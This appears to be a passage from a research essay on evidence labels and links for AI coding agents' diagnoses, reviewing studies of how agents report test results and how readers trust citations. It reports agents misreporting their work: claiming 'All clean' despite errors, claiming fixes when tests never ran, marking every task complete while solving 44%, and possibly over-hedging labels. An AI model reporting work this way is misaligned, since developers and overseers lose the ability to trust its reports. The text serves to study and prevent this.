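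This summary has 74 words, the same as the original. It still includes the line and the number of tests, but it also gives the developer an experiment that would rule out the wrong cause.

The software running the agent should fill in the record and the version from its own log. It can also label a claim "untested" if the claim's record won't open, as in SAURON, and remove an "executed" label if the code changes after the run, the standard Chen and colleagues applied to the `verified` flag. A detector can then check whether the record supports the wording of the claim.

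Separate fields may also stop agents from leaving out information. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, agents could ask for human help through a form with fields for the obstacle, the help they needed and the condition for resuming work. An AI judge found each of these complete in more than 99% of 3,149 requests. The form had no field for the agent's progress, including what it had verified, and 36% of the requests covered this only partly.

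The record should show the output itself, not only a link. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the program prints that line even when it finds errors, and a later check found one. Seeing the line next to the claim would have given a reader some reason to ask what else the program had printed.

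An "executed" label also has to give the result, including whether the test started. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair that broke a function the testing program needed. Both requested sets of tests stopped before running any test, but the agent still claimed it had fixed the bug. Gao records such results as unknown, since the tests neither passed nor failed.

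### When a real test doesn't cover the claim

A claim can be false even when every field in its label is accurate. One of Gao's cases involved Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory briefly before sending it, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In one part of Django, this command did nothing. An AI agent changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but left the command itself broken.

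The test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had occurred. The writes had caused one, so the test passed and the agent reported the bug as fixed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and gave the command again, no flush occurred. The repair had also broken outputs that accept writes but have no flush command.

A label reading "executed, test log, current version" would have been correct here, but only an accurate scope field would have revealed the problem, by showing that the test detects a flush from any source. Gao's own evidence records therefore include the operation that produced the result, the version, and the test.

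Scope is hard for models to get right. In another experiment, Gao asked two models to interpret test results. All 122 usable answers gave the correct verdict, but 16 misreported the facts behind it and another 11 claimed more than the evidence supported. If such errors were as common with labels, a developer who saw only "passed" would miss them in about one answer in five.

### When the result comes from another version

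Software can catch mismatches like the earlier one, where a health check passed on the old version of a service, as long as it reads the versions from the running system and not from the agent's report.

The version field has to identify the data and the configuration too, because the code's version isn't always enough. Suppose the agent reruns the nightly job on last week's sales, from before the eu-west region opened. The job finishes, and the label correctly names the current code, but the rerun didn't include the data that triggers the crash.

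A test's result can also depend on what the program did earlier. Gao tested a program that unpacks compressed files and was supposed to request no extra memory while doing so. The faulty version requested four bytes the first time it unpacked an empty file and none after a warm-up run. A test that began after the warm-up would have passed, even if it ran the faulty version on the same empty file.

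### When the cause lies between two observed facts

Suppose a log records that the cache reloaded and the job crashed, both at 2:00:03. An agent could label both facts as observed, with valid links, and write that the job crashed because of the reload. The links would support the claim that both events happened, but not that the reload caused the crash.

The causal step therefore needs its own row and its own evidence, usually two runs that differ in only one respect. Gao did this after a repair that made two changes to pytest, a Python testing tool, stopped it from starting. Pytest started again when Gao undid only the first change, but not when Gao undid only the second, so the first change had caused the failure. For the nightly job, a developer could run the program with and without an entry for eu-west in the configuration file. If it crashed only without the entry, that would be strong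 evidence that the missing entry caused the crash.

A successful repair can't replace this comparison, because a repair can work even when the explanation is false. Gao gave agents AI-written notes about a bug in a C++ library, and the resulting repairs passed all 32 checks. According to the notes, the bug was in the position that a function returned after changing a list. But the original code had returned the right position in all 32 cases, and the list was wrong in 12 of them.

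### What it costs to check and read

Because it runs experiments, AutoSD could take about five times as long to produce a repair as asking the model for one directly. For SAURON, switching off claim verification reduced the cost by 40%. Investigating each requirement separately, instead of grouping those that shared evidence, raised the cost by 63%. Giving the model the whole log tripled the cost and improved F1 by only 0.01.

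It therefore makes sense to check related claims together, open only the relevant parts of the log and, as Yang and colleagues recommend, spend the most effort on claims that determine what a developer accepts, merges or deploys.

Labels also give the developer more to read. The table for the nightly job is more than twice as long as the original diagnosis. Kang and colleagues tried to limit this by showing each hypothesis as a single line, coloured green, red or yellow for supported, rejected or undecided, which readers could open to see the full experiment. Even so, only one of the six professional developers was satisfied with them, and professionals complained that the explanations were too wordy. They also wanted the explanations to refer to what the program was supposed to do, which a list of debugger values doesn't show.

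Agents could also make labels useless by being too cautious. If developers penalise only false claims, an agent can avoid the penalty by labelling every claim untested, even those it tested. Yang and colleagues suggest evaluating this with three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

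## Do evidence labels and links change what readers believe and do?

Readers judge a claim better when they can easily see whether the evidence beside it fails to match. But the mere presence of links can also raise trust, and many people never open them. None of the available experiments tested evidence labels on bug diagnoses. The closest one tested security-warning explanations that linked to the code, and the others come from fact-checking, data analysis and web search.

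### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation helps people make decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. They reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks to see when a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation made the answer easy to verify, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

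Their main example is a maze. To check an AI's claim that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve it, unless the AI draws the path, which takes seconds to follow. Most explanations in the 24 other tasks instead showed what had influenced the AI, such as certain words in a review. An AI can rely on sensible-looking words and still misjudge the review.

Software suits verification because developers can test many claims by running code. However, a check may be conclusive in only one direction. A drawn path that runs through a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, if the nightly job still crashes with reloading switched off, the race didn't cause the crash, but if the job finishes, another fault in the reloading could still be to blame.

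Fok and Weld also describe a harder maze with three exits, where the person must find the exit with the shortest route. They predict that drawing a single route would not help much, because the person couldn't see whether the other routes were longer, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. Diagnosing a bug is often similar, because it means claiming that one cause explains the crash better than the alternatives. Evidence about the race alone isn't enough to determine what happened to the nightly job. The developer also needs to see whether the configuration file has an entry for eu-west.

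### Security warnings linked to the code

Static analysis tools search a program's code for weaknesses without running it. Some of their security warnings are false, and developers often dismiss warnings they can't interpret. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a code editor plugin that uses a language model to explain these warnings. The model doesn't affect which warnings the analysis tool reports.

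Two earlier studies shaped the current version. In the first, 20 people judged warnings from screenshots, using a prototype for some and an existing tool for others. Thirteen preferred the prototype, and its explanations averaged 4.24 out of 6, compared with 3.45 for the existing tool. But people were not detectably better with it at telling real warnings from false ones. The prototype also sometimes explained a false warning as if it were real.

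The second study was a workshop with 19 practitioners and researchers. They liked being able to follow unsafe data through the code, but couldn't always see how the written explanation related to that path. They wanted less text, a very short summary and clear sources.

Johnson and colleagues then redesigned SAFE. Each explanation now opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by short sections on what is wrong, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. Further detail stays hidden until the reader asks for it. The plugin lists each step the unsafe data takes, links each step to its line of code, and keeps the tool's original message available. Before writing, the model has to look up the rule that triggered the warning and read the relevant code. The old version gave the model only the warning and a short extract.

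In the main experiment, 24 people used both versions, with a different set of five warnings and 15 minutes for each version. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and which set of warnings went with each. Half of the ten warnings were false. The code came from an unpublished training application, so the models were unlikely to have seen it.

| Measure | Old version | New version | p-value |
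|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (out of 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Warnings sorted correctly into real and false | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Minutes per warning | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |

The improvement in fixes is promising but not established. Two coders who didn't know which version each participant had used rated the proposed fixes on a four-level scale. The odds of a better rating were 2.6 times as high with the new version, but the 95% confidence interval (0.93 to 7.09) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants also rated the new version 0.67 points out of 5 higher for clear next steps, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

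The result for sorting warnings is much less informative because participants reached only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, usually two or three per set. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between versions would be about 18 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a considerable benefit or harm from the new version.

The experiment also can't show how much the links contributed, because the layout, the content and the way the model produced its explanations all changed together. Many participants attributed the difference to how the explanations were organised. Still, of the 16 people with usable activity logs for the new version, 11 used the links to jump from a step to the code, 106 times in total.

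### Was it a failure that trust stayed the same?

Johnson and colleagues designed the links partly to make explanations more trustworthy, but trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 points out of 5. They conclude that tying explanations to the code helps people understand a warning more than it helps them believe it.

The interviews support this interpretation. Twenty of the 24 participants said the developer should make the final judgment, and participants based their trust on their own reading of the code. They valued the links for taking them to the right place quickly. Six said that the links or the marks in the code made them more confident, while two said the marks made the work easier but didn't make the assessment more believable. These comments are only suggestive, because interviewers asked directly about evidence and trust in just 11 of the 24 sessions, and the two people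 who coded the interviews agreed on less than half of the passages they compared.

Trust should also have stayed the same for a simpler reason. The question was about "the tool's assessment of the vulnerabilities", and both versions explained warnings from the same analysis tool. Half of those warnings were false either way. A better explanation did not make the warnings more accurate, so a large rise in trust would have been a bad sign.

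Trust ratings could stay the same even if people judged the warnings better, because trusting real warnings more and false ones less could cancel out in a single rating. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because participants rated their trust once per set of warnings instead of once per warning. The published accuracy figures also combine mistakes on real warnings with mistakes on false ones.

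### Who opens the evidence?

People can benefit from evidence only if they look at it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) found that people used evidence much more when it was on the same page as the answer.

The researchers gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could click to open. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

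About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Having the documents on the page probably helped, and the task itself may have too, because fact-checking invites people to look at evidence. In a pilot, participants focused so heavily on the documents that they neglected the AI's verdict and explanations, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

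Explanations reduced this checking. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had an explanation. However, the lower rate of checking did not clearly make people accept more errors:

| What people saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
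| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |

Discrimination was nearly the same in all three groups. The explanations quoted or summarised specific parts of the documents, so some readers may have needed to open only one document to check them. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The margin of error for the share of wrong verdicts that participants used is at least 8 percentage points, so explanations could still have had a modest effect.

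People used more than a third of the wrong verdicts even though they all had access to the documents. The experiment doesn't show how many they would have used without that access. People who trusted the AI more also relied on the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so those who most need to check the evidence may be the least likely to do so.

Evidence can contain persuasive detail of its own. When Warren and colleagues removed source names, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A developer could make the same mistake with a log full of exact times and values that have nothing to do with the crash.

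### Linking a claim to the steps that produced it

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a closer match to evidence labels. Their chatbot analyses records of visits to a shopping website. Users can point to a figure it gives and see which visits the chatbot selected, what it calculated and what it found, without reading any code.

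In each of two experiments, 90 people rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group saw the analysis steps, another saw the code and its output, and a third saw only the claims. All ten claims were correct in the first experiment, and the groups gave them average ratings of 2.55, 2.44 and 0.93 respectively. In the second experiment, four of the ten were wrong:

| What people saw | Rating of correct claims | Rating of wrong claims |
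|---|---|---|
| Analysis steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 |

In the second experiment, the display showed the analysis steps and also marked each wrong claim and the conflicting evidence in red, so people had to notice and accept a correction rather than find the error themselves. The steps' apparent, very large effect therefore shows that readers respond to an accurate warning. It doesn't show what they would do with an unmarked record or with a marker that made mistakes.

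The group given the code saw no such marks, so its results better show the effect of raw evidence. These participants rated correct claims 2.4 points higher than wrong ones, although about half had little or no coding experience. People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher. Raw evidence seems to have helped, but the average rating of wrong claims was still close to neutral.

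Two of the errors resembled a test that doesn't cover the claim. In one, the chatbot said that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but it had calculated that figure from visits by people of every age. An evidence label with an accurate scope field would reveal this error, but a label reading only "executed" would not.

Marking errors also lowered people's rating of the system's overall reliability, from 1.80 with the code to 0.77 with the marked steps, even though the claims were the same. The lower rating is reasonable for a chatbot that gets four in ten claims wrong, but it gives companies a reason not to mark errors so clearly. Law and colleagues only asked people to rate the claims, the system's reliability and their own understanding of the system, so it is unclear whether marking errors would have led to better decisions.

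### Do bad citations raise trust?

The main objection to labels and links is that they could become another detail that makes readers wrongly think an answer has been checked. A reader who has learned to doubt line numbers might start trusting links instead. Experiments with bad citations give this objection some support, though less than their abstracts suggest.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

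Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Adding the first citation raised trust, but adding four more made no significant difference. In a model that adjusts for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less than that.

Random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The margin of error is at least 0.2, so this rise could easily be chance, and the abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust is not well supported. The experiment does show that people rated answers lower when the citations were irrelevant, although they rarely examined the citations. They pointed to a citation, which displayed its web address, for only 9.8% of the answers that had one. Answers whose random citations had been checked scored 7.55, about the same as answers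 with no citations.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read the answers Google's AI search gave to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Adding references raised trust, and including an invalid one made no detectable difference.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers replaced only one reference per answer, and did so for only seven of the nine questions. Google's answers to the other two, on inflation and vaccines, already contained references that the AI had made up, so both versions were the same. For inflation, these references still significantly raised trust. That is more direct evidence that bad references can persuade people, though it comes from a single question.

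The seven altered answers, each with one bad reference among several good ones, also resemble the diagnosis of the nightly job, where an untested cause appears among details that the agent really checked. If readers judge the references as a set, three genuine "executed" or "observed" labels in a diagnosis could make its untested cause more believable.

A link can even be a sign that a citation is invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder examined citations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Links appeared in 18% of the invented citations but only 5% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.28, so a citation with a link was less likely to be real. Those models are old, but a reader who took a link as a sign that the citation had been checked would have been misled.

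The same work describes a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. People's accounts of how they use evidence labels may be just as unreliable.

### What software can check about a label

Supporters of evidence labels can reply that software can check a label more thoroughly than an ordinary citation, because it can compare an "executed" label with the agent's log and the current code. For a web citation, software can easily confirm that the page exists, but deciding whether the page supports the claim requires interpretation. Kim and colleagues found that real, relevant sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and they presume that junk or broken links would not do so.

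This reply holds for the parts of a label that record an event, such as what ran, when, on which version and with what result. It doesn't hold for claims about what a test covers or what caused an observed result, because checking those takes interpretation, just as checking a citation does. Another model can do the interpreting, but even FaithDetector missed about 13% of unfaithful claims. Auditing is therefore better at preventing false labels than misleading ones.

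A log also can't show why the model gave its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then add a citation that is correct but did not affect the answer. A developer repairing one bug can ignore this if the cited evidence supports the claim.

### What this means for the design of explanations

A short summary should come first. Participants in both early SAFE studies found the explanations too long, and in the later experiment only 6 of 16 people opened the additional detail, 12 times in total. Since many readers will stop at the summary, it has to include whether the agent tested the cause. In the nightly job, a summary that gave the race condition as the cause, with "untested" appearing only in a hidden table, would repeat the original problem.

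Readers should be able to open the evidence on demand, close to the claim and in readable form. Warren and colleagues' participants opened documents on the same page far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants followed links. Ding and colleagues' citations were also on the page, but pointing to one revealed only a web address, and few people did so. For a bug, the relevant lines of the log would probably be more useful than a file name. The evidence should also include any result that distinguishes the proposed cause from other possible causes, as in the maze with three exits.

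Unchecked claims should be at least as prominent as checked ones. Li and Aral highlighted statements in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, and in some answers also highlighted well-supported statements in green. Trust fell in both cases, but more with orange alone. Lower trust would be right for the nightly job, where the cause is untested. But Li and Aral measured trust in whole answers, so doubt about one statement may have made readers doubt others that deserved belief. Like two-sided explanations, warnings could make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

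People also spent less time on the highlighted answers, which had no links to follow. A warning may therefore work better if it includes a way to resolve the doubt, such as a command that reruns the job with reloading switched off. To avoid overwhelming the reader, a tool could reserve its most visible warnings for claims that the repair depends on.

Finally, the software running the agent should set the labels from its own log. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar rule for deciding when an agent's work is complete. The agent can report that an attempt is ready for verification, but only independently observed evidence can mark the work as done. Each result also stays tied to the versions of the work and the checking program, and to the environment used. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time, so it would have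 labelled every task "complete" if it had set its own labels, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of them.
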